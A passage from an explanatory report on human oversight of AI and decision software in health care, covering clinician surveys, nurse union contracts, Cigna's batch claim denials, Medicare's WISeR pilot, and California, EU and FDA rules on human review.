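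The European society also wants hospitals to keep monitoring performance, and van de Sande and colleagues would measure it separately with and without AI. Hospitals need monitoring to notice a decline, though it can't prevent one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 800 of her unaided colonoscopies from before the change and 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each on AI-free days. A hospital could instead pool results across a department, or test each doctor on recorded videos with known answers, including polyps that the AI had missed.

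A test like that would sometimes identify a doctor who does well with AI and badly without it. She might be safe to work while the software is running, but her hospital shouldn't count on her to catch what the AI misses.

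## What surveys, training and union contracts show about fear of replacement

Medical students in Germany see AI as more of a threat to their professional identity than practising clinicians do, although both groups expect it to improve care. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues surveyed 93 students and 65 clinicians online between November 2024 and February 2025 for *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026). Respondents said how they expected AI to affect practical matters, such as the speed of diagnosis, and relationships, such as communication with patients. They also rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with six statements about threats to their expertise, confidence and reputation.

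Participants were optimistic about the practical changes (an average of 3.96) and close to neutral on the threat (3.13). Students scored about half a point higher on threat than clinicians. People who expected more from AI or had more experience of it were not clearly less worried, so showing doctors how useful a tool is may not calm them.

However, none of the six statements behind the threat score mentions losing a job. The one that won most agreement (3.93) was that doctors will have to keep updating their skills to stay relevant, which a person can believe without feeling threatened. Without that statement, the average falls to about 2.97, just below neutral. The students were also 12 years younger on average and had little or no experience of practice, so Moldt and colleagues can't tell which of these differences explains their greater concern.

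### Three stories about a clinician and an AI

In a second part of the study, 68 other clinicians each read one of three short stories. The researchers assigned one story to clinicians born on the 1st to the 10th of a month, another to those born on the 11th to the 20th, and the third to the rest. This is nearly as good as random assignment, since people don't choose their birthdays.

In the intensive care story, an AI recommends a treatment that departs from clinical guidelines and explains little of its reasoning. In the emergency story, a team has to decide quickly and disagrees with the AI. In the cancer story, a patient and her doctor consider an AI's recommendation tailored to her, which also falls outside the guidelines. The clinicians then rated how much they agreed with statements about explanation, trust and responsibility.

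| Story | Need for an explanation | Trust in the AI | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 4.47 | 3.11 | 4.36 |
| Emergency | 3.92 | 3.21 | 4.16 |
| Cancer | 4.54 | 3.33 | 4.45 |

Only the need for an explanation differed significantly between the stories. It was lowest in the emergency story, perhaps because there is no time to read one, but the stories differed in too many ways to be sure. When faced with trade-offs, the clinicians tended to agree that they would refuse advice they didn't understand, and to disagree that trust could replace understanding.

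Each story had only 21 to 24 readers, so the study could detect only large differences. All 68 clinicians were taking a course in medical teaching at Tübingen, which may attract people who think a lot about responsibility. Answers to the three responsibility questions agreed poorly with one another, so the responsibility column is the least reliable.

The stories varied the clinical situation but not whether the doctor had a guaranteed final say. The researchers measured identity threat only in the earlier survey, which had different participants.

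### Fear for the job, and other fears

Four other studies give a better idea of what health workers fear. For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 family doctors, geriatricians, nurses and pharmacists in the English West Midlands. Most of them discussed a planned AI tool that would help choose an antidepressant for a fictional patient with several long-term illnesses. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 staff from eight institutions.

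*Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alhazmi, 2025) surveyed 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care staff at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, and interviewed 11.

Few of the people interviewed expected to lose their jobs. In Britain, 14 of the 20 thought it unrealistic that AI would replace them entirely. One family doctor at first thought "it's going to take our jobs" but changed his mind because general practice has so much "subtlety and nuance". At Emory, 2 of the 57 called AI "potentially disruptive", and about half called it helpful but supplementary.

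The British doctors' confidence rests on beliefs about what software can't do. One doubted that a computer could tell over the phone that a depressed patient sounded brighter. Such beliefs can become outdated, and 18 of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care. Radiologists kept their jobs after 2016 mainly because demand for scans grew, not because software couldn't learn to read images.

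Fear for clinical judgement was much more common. In Jordan, 17 of the 22 worried that AI would give wrong answers that sounded certain. A surgeon explained that junior doctors usually sound hesitant or give some other sign when they are wrong, whereas a confident answer from AI gives a junior colleague no reason to question it. At Emory, 79% agreed that relying too much on AI endangers patients. Three-quarters would trust its advice on a stable patient, but only 44% would trust it on a critically ill one. An intensive care doctor there thought that their own generation was already worse at examining patients than the previous one, and that younger colleagues were worse still.

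Some people feared losing status. A British family doctor insisted that the clinician must make the final decision and never wanted to see the day "when I will become a servant of an AI". All 20 British interviewees worried about AI's effect on their relationship with patients, and for many that relationship is what makes the work worth doing.

Junior doctors in Jordan were more enthusiastic. One in his second year of emergency medicine said an AI that suggested a diagnosis he might have missed would be like "a silent supervisor". Beginners can welcome help with their patients now and still wonder what their expertise will be worth in 20 years, so this need not conflict with the German finding that students are the most worried. The juniors in Jordan were also the most anxious about their lack of training.

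The studies differed most on fear of blame. Only 3 of the 20 British interviewees raised it, and one of them said he'd be comfortable only if the technology company took the liability. In Jordan almost everyone was concerned, because they knew of no law on who answers for an AI's mistake. A cardiologist there said that after a bad outcome, a doctor who overruled the AI when it was right will be asked why, while one who followed it when it was wrong is still the responsible professional. "It is not a level playing field," he said. Many of the Jordanian staff said they would ignore AI and practise as before until the law was clear.

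The counts from Britain and Jordan aren't strictly comparable, because the Jordanian interviewers asked everyone about accountability, which produced more answers about it. Even so, the fear is reasonable where no law covers accountability.

### Trusting AI and still wanting the last word

The Saudi survey suggests that physicians can trust AI and still want human oversight. Of the 201 physicians, 82% trusted AI recommendations at least partly and 64% thought AI would always need human oversight, so at least 46% held both views. Only 39% thought physicians should be accountable for errors that arise from using AI, so some who wanted human oversight apparently did not think physicians should be held accountable.

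These figures are doubtful because the sample is odd. Alhazmi recruited through posters and social media, and 15 respondents said they were aged 18 to 25, held a diploma and had three to five years' experience as a physician, though few people could have finished medical school that early. Only 26% of respondents had used AI in the previous year, so most were judging something they hadn't used recently.

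In a US poll reported in Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*, all but one of the 116 respondents (99%) agreed that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted clinical recommendations. Sermo, an online network for doctors that sells surveys of its members, ran the poll itself on 30 July 2026 and collected all the responses within five hours. It describes the respondents as physicians, but they included nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

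Most American doctors very likely want the final say, but people who answer a quick online poll within five hours aren't a random sample, and it is easy for a doctor to agree that doctors should be in charge. Although the respondents almost unanimously wanted final authority, more than half would give some of it up. Asked whether AI recommendations should ever go straight to patients without a physician's review, 42% said review should always come first, 49% would allow exceptions in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 9% would allow it in most situations.

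The poll also doesn't show why doctors want the authority. Sermo didn't report how afraid the respondents were of losing work, skill or status. A doctor might agree with the statement because she fears for her job, has seen a chatbot recommend the wrong dose, or thinks patients deserve someone accountable for the decision.

### Does learning about AI reduce the fear?

Hospitals and universities often propose education as the remedy, and many health workers want it. Among the 22 Emory staff who had used AI at work, 12 named poor training as a barrier, as did 86 of 201 physicians in the Saudi survey. *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare* (Syeda, Alriyami and colleagues, 2026) reports little formal training and strong demand for it among medical and dental trainees in the United Arab Emirates. Only 154 of the 2,151 people invited replied, however, and they were probably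 the most interested.

The evidence that education reduces fear is correlational and comes mostly from nursing. *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of oncology nurses, found that those who felt more ready for AI and liked it more were less anxious about it. It cites an earlier study by Liu and colleagues in which nurses who knew more about AI were also less anxious. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* proposes that understanding AI leads students to view it more favourably, which makes them more confident about using it and therefore less anxious.

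Causation could also run the other way, because students who are calm about AI may be more likely to choose to learn about it. *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* describes students with negative attitudes avoiding AI-related learning. The study found that a positive attitude had the strongest link with low anxiety, and it recommends lectures on career prospects. But a positive attitude and a lack of anxiety are nearly the same thing, so the link is little evidence that such lectures would reduce anxiety.

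Other results do not fit this idea well. *Sociodemographic factors, anxiety and attitudes toward generative artificial intelligence among nurses* cites a study in which most nurses knew that AI is used in health care but still had medium to high anxiety. In Germany, experience with AI had no clear effect on identity threat.

None of these studies measured the same people's fear before and after a course, and none had an untaught comparison group, so they can't show how much teaching changes fear or how long any relief lasts. Penda's clinicians in Nairobi credited training with easing their early fears, but they were recalling those fears later, and the tool had improved in the meantime.

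A nursing school could run a fair test without much difficulty. It could randomly assign 100 of its 200 students to take a ten-hour AI course this term and the rest to take it next year. It would ask all 200 about their fears before the course, just after it and again before the second group starts. The comparison group matters because news of hospital layoffs could frighten everyone, or a good new tool could reassure them, regardless of the course. The school should also ask separately about jobs, skills, standing and blame, which general anxiety scales combine, because a course might reduce one fear while increasing another.

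### How teaching might help, and how it might not

People most often propose that training might ease fear by teaching clinicians a tool's limits. A radiologist in Jordan wanted trainee doctors to learn to read validation studies, which test how well an AI performs, as they now learn to read drug trials. They would ask which patients the tool was tested on and where it failed. A doctor who knows that an AI learned from American prescribing data has a specific reason to check its choice of antibiotic in Amman, where bacteria resist different drugs. Knowing this should frighten her less than a vague sense that the AI might be wrong, and it also makes her better at reviewing its advice.

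Several of the Jordanian staff also wanted to practice on simulated cases in which the AI fails, before they meet a failure with a real patient. At Emory, staff complained that new systems had arrived with little or no explanation and no chance to ask questions. A resident there did not want a class, an online course or a PowerPoint. Staff preferred to learn from a "super user", a colleague with extra training who can help during a shift.

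Staff might also fear a tool less if they helped choose or design it, because they would know what it is for and could object early. This is plausible, but the effect of being involved is hard to separate from the effect of improvements to the tool. Penda's clinicians, for example, helped remove useless warnings, and staff would be happier with fewer of those whether or not they had helped.

Learning more can also give people better reasons to be afraid. A kidney specialist may feel safer in her job after learning how often chatbots invent references, then reasonably feel less safe after reading how far GPT-5 outscored unaided doctors on hard kidney cases. A psychiatrist in Jordan feared liability because he knew that the law there had no rule on who would be liable.

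A course that leaves students more worried hasn't necessarily failed, because teaching should aim for fears that match the real risks. In Jordan, staff with little digital experience tended to accept or reject AI entirely, while those who knew more trusted it for only some tasks. A hospital that judges its course by how relaxed people feel afterwards has an incentive to leave out the bad news.

### No test of the final say itself

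None of these studies isolates the effect of a guaranteed final say on clinicians' fear. The British interviews come closest. In them, 16 of the 20 interviewees wanted an experienced clinician and an informed patient to oversee any decision that an AI advises on, but the interviews don't show whether having that guarantee would reassure them. Moldt and colleagues describe an experiment by Ackerhans and colleagues with an imaginary sepsis tool, which examined how explanations, fit with the daily workflow and accountability affected trust and identity threat. Researchers could run a similar experiment in which half the participants get a tool they may overrule and half get one they must obey, and then ask both groups about each fear.

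These studies provide some indirect evidence. Almost all the doctors in them already make the final decision about their patients, yet many still fear being replaced. Having the final say may reduce their fear, but it doesn't remove it.

### Nurses carry the risk without the authority

The guarantee of a final say offers many nurses less, because the final say usually belongs to someone else. An intensive care nurse in Jordan said that when a doctor gives an order based on an AI's advice and she thinks it is wrong, telling him that the AI might be mistaken "is not how it works here". "Nurses carry risk but not authority," she said. The Emory researchers left nurses out of an exercise on treating septic shock because its decisions might have been outside a nurse's scope of practice.

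Nurses make many clinical decisions themselves, such as how often to check a patient and when to call a doctor. A nutritionist in Jordan worried that hospitals would train only doctors to use AI, although nurses and other staff would be the ones using it at the bedside.

National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, called in 2024 for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care. According to Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026), 12% of the members the union surveyed said AI now played a part in handovers between shifts. Of those, 48% said the AI's assessments of patients didn't match their own. Those nurses were about 6% of everyone who answered, and a mismatch doesn't show whose assessment was right. The union also objects to using AI to watch and discipline staff, and to weak protection of patients' data.

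Having the final say over AI recommendations would not resolve some of the nurses' complaints. Peter Lazes and Paul Clark of Penn State University told Jacobin that managers use AI to draw up schedules in which shifts no longer overlap, and handovers are done electronically. A nurse going off duty then can't tell the next nurse in person that a patient's daughter manages his tablets. AI also writes notes that nurses have to correct, and the nurses are liable for its mistakes.

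### The Montefiore contract

Nurses at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, won protections against AI in a contract that ended a 41-day strike in February 2026. Under the contract, the hospital will not require nurses to use AI that conflicts with or overrides their "reasonable clinical decision making". If AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, the hospital must meet the union to "avoid those impacts".

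A dispute over the staffing clause soon followed. Twelve of the nurses did utilization review, checking that records described each patient's treatment in a way that insurance would cover. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) reports that a letter of 28 May abolished their posts from 12 July. The work went to Datavant, an outside company. The nurses' union, the New York State Nurses Association, says that Datavant relies heavily on AI and that Montefiore never held the required meeting. By mid-July the union had filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract. It later filed another because nurses suspected that managers were doing some of the work.

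Montefiore calls the tool a "nonclinical program" that helps with paperwork. Its executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. TechSpot's headline, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, states the union's version as fact, but how much of the work AI now does is still disputed.

Both sides overstate their case. Shaiju Kalathil, a nurse on the union's board, warned of deaths from misdiagnosis, but these nurses weren't diagnosing anyone. The hospital's label "nonclinical" is too dismissive, since describing a patient's treatment correctly requires understanding it, and a refused claim can be costly and hard to appeal.

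Under the contract, the union has to show that AI caused the loss of staff, but a contractor has the facts it needs, and the hospital says it doesn't have them. A stronger clause would require the hospital to find out what technology its contractors use, or would cover any new technology or outsourcing, whether or not it involves AI. Even if the union wins, the clause as Jacobin describes it guarantees only a meeting and doesn't protect the jobs.

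The right to override didn't help these nurses, because it only protects a nurse's decisions while she has the job, and Montefiore removed the posts. An older kind of protection did help, a displacement clause that lets nurses with more seniority move into other jobs at the hospital. None of the twelve has to be out of work, though some have chosen to retire. Losing the work they knew is a real loss, but a much smaller one than losing their pay.

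### Kaiser's agreement and a first in Pittsburgh

In August 2025, Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care company, agreed on a contract article about AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff. *AI and Technology* (2025) commits both sides to "timely communication" about technology that affects people's roles. It also describes compassion and human touch as essential to good care.

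MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* calls Kaiser's agreement with its unions the first comprehensive one of its kind at a major American health care employer. Workers are to have a say at every stage, from deciding which problems AI should solve to designing the tools and training the staff. A small group of senior people sets the strategy, and thousands of teams on the wards and in the clinics suggest uses. The article draws on *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026). Kochan also co-wrote a book on Kaiser's partnership with its unions, so he knows it well and may be inclined to view it favorably.

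At Montefiore, the staffing clause takes effect after AI has already eliminated nursing jobs or harmed nurses' work. Kaiser is supposed to involve staff before it buys the software, when changing course is easiest. But being involved doesn't give staff a veto, so managers can listen to their objections and go ahead anyway.

The partnership also didn't prevent conflict in the rest of the bargaining. Maui Now reports two work stoppages before the final contracts, including a five-week strike in California and Hawaii. Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced only in April 2026 that union members had ratified 52 local agreements.

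How firmly the AI article binds Kaiser depends on which document contains it. OFNHP (2026), a union of nurses and other health workers in the Alliance, told its members that wages, benefits and working conditions would now be in local contracts, which lets the union file grievances over violations. The partnership's funding and structures went into a separate addendum. A nurse whose managers ignore the right to be consulted on AI has a complaint they must answer if that right is in a local contract, but she may have to rely more on goodwill if it is only in the partnership documents.

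In October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract, less than a month after showing they were overwhelmingly willing to strike. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) calls the contract's AI protections a first. But staffing was the major issue in the negotiations, according to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026), and the nurses praised the deal for investing in staffing and retention. When a nurse has too many patients, another colleague may improve safety more than any contract clause about AI.

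### A clause or a course?

Suppose a nurse's ward uses software to predict which patients will fall. It rates an elderly man as low risk and suggests checking on him every four hours. But the nurse has just watched him grip the furniture on his way to the bathroom, so she wants to check every hour.

A good course would help her see that the software is wrong because it relies on the record, and nobody has recorded how he walks. It would also give her the confidence to say so, but it would not stop her manager from telling her to follow the software anyway. A clause like Montefiore's would prevent that if her decision was reasonable, but it wouldn't help her notice the problem. Neither would give her time for 24 checks a day instead of six. That depends on how many nurses are on the ward, which the staffing terms cover.

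Training also doesn't limit an employer's power to abolish a post. The twelve nurses at Montefiore could have been experts on AI and still received the same letter. If an employer offers lectures on career prospects while it negotiates with a contractor to take over the work, its staff would be right to feel deceived. A union contract at least gives them something to enforce, although enforcement is slow. The Montefiore dispute was still going on in early December, about five months after the first grievance. Contracts also expire, and they protect only people who have a union.

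Kaiser's experience suggests that reassurance works better when the person giving it can help enforce it. Frontline staff there were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew personally reassured them. This may be because people tend to believe colleagues they have worked with for years, but a union representative, unlike a trainer, can also file a grievance if the promise turns out to be false.

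## Insurance denials and the laws that require a human decision

The twelve nurses who lost their posts at Montefiore checked records so that insurers would pay for patients' care. Insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide when not to pay. In many American states, an insurer may refuse a claim on medical grounds only after one of these doctors has reviewed it. A medical director who has never met the patient therefore decides whether insurance covers a blood test, even though the family doctor may have the final say on whether the patient needs it.

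### How Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches

ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 on how medical directors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, did this job. It worked with another outlet, The Capitol Forum, and relied on internal documents and former employees. Cigna called the process PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to their account, it worked like this:

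1. A patient has a test or treatment, and the clinic sends Cigna a claim naming the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software compares the two with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that procedure.
3. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically.
4. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary and sends it to a medical director.
5. The medical director signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and each patient gets a letter with a doctor's name on it.

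Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in batches, taking an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, or about 100 hours in total. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 75 doctors over the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would take about one working week at the average speed.

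If this account is right, PxDx is an extreme case of review in name only. The software, which Cigna adopted more than a decade ago, only looks up pairs in a list that people wrote, so it isn't AI in today's sense. But a more sophisticated system could send cases to the same queue, and a doctor's 1.2-second review would be no more meaningful.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had considered his records, so reviewing a patient's records doesn't guarantee a sensible decision.

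### The protection that came from a slow review

The usual way of denying a claim, in which a nurse screens it and a doctor reviews it, could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay the bill for cheap tests. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that insurers don't want to spend more on reviewing a claim than on paying it.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. Its staff estimated that PxDx would deny 17,800 of these claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. Reviewing each claim conventionally would probably have lost the company money.

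The legal requirement for a doctor's decision had therefore protected patients partly by making denials expensive, even when no doctor looked at their claims. Once a signature took about a second, most of that protection disappeared, although the medical directors kept the same formal authority. Patients could still appeal a PxDx denial, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so.

Muney defends the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, including some for care it considered useless or harmful. He says that manual review would require many more medical directors, and that patients benefit from lower health care costs. He has a point about simple coding errors, which Medicare also rejects automatically. But Medicare's system doesn't reject claims on medical grounds, whereas Cigna told patients in its letters that their care had not been medically necessary.

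The requirement kept some medical directors employed, but it did little to improve the work itself. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard that rewarded, or at least recorded, how fast they cleared PxDx cases. Penda Health's scores in Nairobi, by contrast, put pressure on clinicians to take warnings seriously.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after the treatment. That is true of the treatment already given, but a patient who gets an unexpected $350 bill may well skip the next test.

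Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the company gave a fuller answer in court. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a denial. It calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gives no other figure. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Even by Cigna's description, the doctor checked a claim form against a policy and not against the patient's medical history.

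Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case against Cigna continue in March 2025. California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions. Drozd was not persuaded because, on the alleged facts, the software denied the claims, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each couldn't even oversee it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) shows how a court might treat nominal review, but it doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did, because a judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

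He took a similar view of the patients' insurance plans, which promised that a medical director would decide. According to Courthouse News, he found that the plan's plain language conflicts with the idea that this promise is kept because "a medical director pushes the button."

The case has since narrowed. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and found that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had stated that PxDx denials come with a particular letter. The three plaintiffs' denials came without that letter, and they had no evidence to contradict the officer. Patients can't easily tell how an insurer reached its decision.

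Another plaintiff left in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Of the two who remain, only Samantha Dababneh still has a claim under California law, because Drozd dismissed the other plaintiff's claim as too late. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October to represent everyone affected, with filings continuing into May 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after the lawsuit began, no court has decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims.

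### Medicare's pilot and its rule for denials

Medicare has begun using AI in similar decisions, under a written rule meant to prevent what Cigna's critics describe. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. One technology company reviews requests in each of six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot applies to more than a dozen procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis.

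Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to implant a nerve stimulator in a woman with chronic pain. The doctor can ask for approval first, known as prior authorization, or operate and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. If the doctor asks first, the company's software helps check the patient's records against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

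CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes automatic approval as the aim "wherever possible", while a denial "cannot be performed solely by technology". Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a clinician must conduct a medical review and confirm that a request fails Medicare's criteria before the company refuses it. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.

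The batch signing ProPublica described would break this rule, because a clinician who never opens a request hasn't reviewed it. Even if the clinician opens the request, software may already have marked it as failing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raises the problem of automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, and here the reviewer's employer gains from that bias.

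Each company earns a share of what Medicare saves when the company refuses a request or claim. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists safeguards against unjustified refusals. The company earns nothing from a refusal that it or an appeal later reverses, it can be paid only once per patient for each service, and it bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones.

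These are real incentives to get decisions right, and in ProPublica's account, Cigna's medical directors had nothing comparable. However, a wrong refusal brings a financial penalty only if an audit catches it or someone challenges it. If the doctor in Ohio gives up, the company keeps its payment. The listed safeguards don't include a minimum time per case or a limit on how many refusals one clinician may sign in a day.

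### What doctors and patients report

Doctors and patients described the pilot as "horrendous" and full of red tape in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). The EFF sued CMS for its records and released about 1,000 pages in September. They show widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). The EFF campaigns against the pilot's secrecy, and doctors who complain are not a random sample. But much of the criticism is supported by CMS's own letters to four of the six companies, sent between January and March and described in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026).

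| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical faults and a late start, and said they didn't affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |
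| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Some had hired extra staff for the paperwork, so in this case AI created administrative work. The delays in Washington continued after the launch. In September, the law firm Parker Poe (2026) reported that CMS had required Virtix to submit a corrective plan for missing the three-day deadline.

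These reports conflict with the official rules on speed, but not necessarily on who makes the denials. A clinician could review every refusal carefully and still send the letter three weeks late, which is roughly Zyter's account of what went wrong. Blank letters and odd patterns of denials are more worrying, because a clinician who had examined a case should be able to give a reason, but they don't prove that nobody examined it. CMS could settle the question by publishing how many refusals each clinician signs, how long each review takes and how often the clinician overturns the software's recommendation. The public learned about PxDx because Cigna kept the first two kinds of figures. Olsen (2026) reports in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that Democrats in Congress have pressed CMS for more data.

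The effect on patients' health is also unclear. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that found significant declines in the procedures the pilot covered. CMS would expect a decline if the pilot were stopping useless operations, but long delays and discouraged doctors would also cause one. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether patients who went without the procedures were better or worse off.

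The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The clinicians who must confirm each refusal work for those companies, so the human with the final say is neither the patient's doctor nor anyone the patient chose. The spending law that lets the pilot continue expires on 11 December, and some lawmakers want the next one to end the pilot.

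### California's SB 1120

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) passed in 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2025. It bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's relevant medical history and individual circumstances.

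The last requirement matters most for PxDx. The older California rule specified who could deny a claim, which let Cigna argue that a doctor's approval was enough. SB 1120 also specifies what the doctor must consider, and a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds hasn't considered any patient's clinical history. Even the version of PxDx that Cigna describes looks hard to defend under SB 1120, because codes and "basic information" on a claim form are not a clinical history. The law also covers reviews after treatment, and because it refers to "other software tools", it wouldn't matter whether PxDx is an algorithm.

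The law would have forbidden batch signing, but regulators would still have had to find out about it. PxDx had been running for more than a decade before journalists obtained Cigna's spreadsheets, and Drozd thinks it may have broken an older rule in force during that time. SB 1120 helps by letting the state inspect the software and requiring insurers to review its performance periodically, but it doesn't require them to record how long a doctor spends on each denial.

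The law also leaves out many patients. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company like Cigna only to process the claims. Federal law exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance rules. California can't regulate Medicare's own reviews either.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act approaches the problem through the design of the software. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

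- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For mammography software, this could mean telling the radiologist which kinds of cancer it tends to miss, reminding her that a low score doesn't rule out cancer, and letting her call a woman back for further tests whatever the score. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these rules cover more of what meaningful review needs than most American laws do. But neither sets a minimum time for each case, and a developer's warning about automation bias may not make a radiologist less prone to it.

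The rules for high-risk AI in medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Until then, EU hospitals can't rely on Article 14 when they buy such devices. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

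Article 14 would probably not have applied to PxDx. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, and PxDx's fixed list of procedures and diagnoses seems to fit that description. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for health insurance as high-risk uses, but it doesn't mention private insurers' decisions on individual claims. Even if the article had applied, PxDx might have complied with it. Cigna's doctors could easily have understood the list and had the power to reject its results, but they had no reason to use that power and no time to do so at that pace.

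A European version of WISeR would be more likely to fall under Article 14, because the Act's high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to decide on access to essential benefits, including health care. The rules for that category have been postponed to 2 December 2027.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, much decision support software never goes through FDA review. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the FDA regulates radiology AI.

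To meet the condition, a program that recommends a drug might show the doctor which facts about the patient it used, how it reached its suggestion and which studies or guidelines support it. The FDA's test is also one of the few official rules that account for the time review takes. The FDA considers how urgent the decision is, because a doctor with seconds to act can't check the reasoning, however clearly it is presented.

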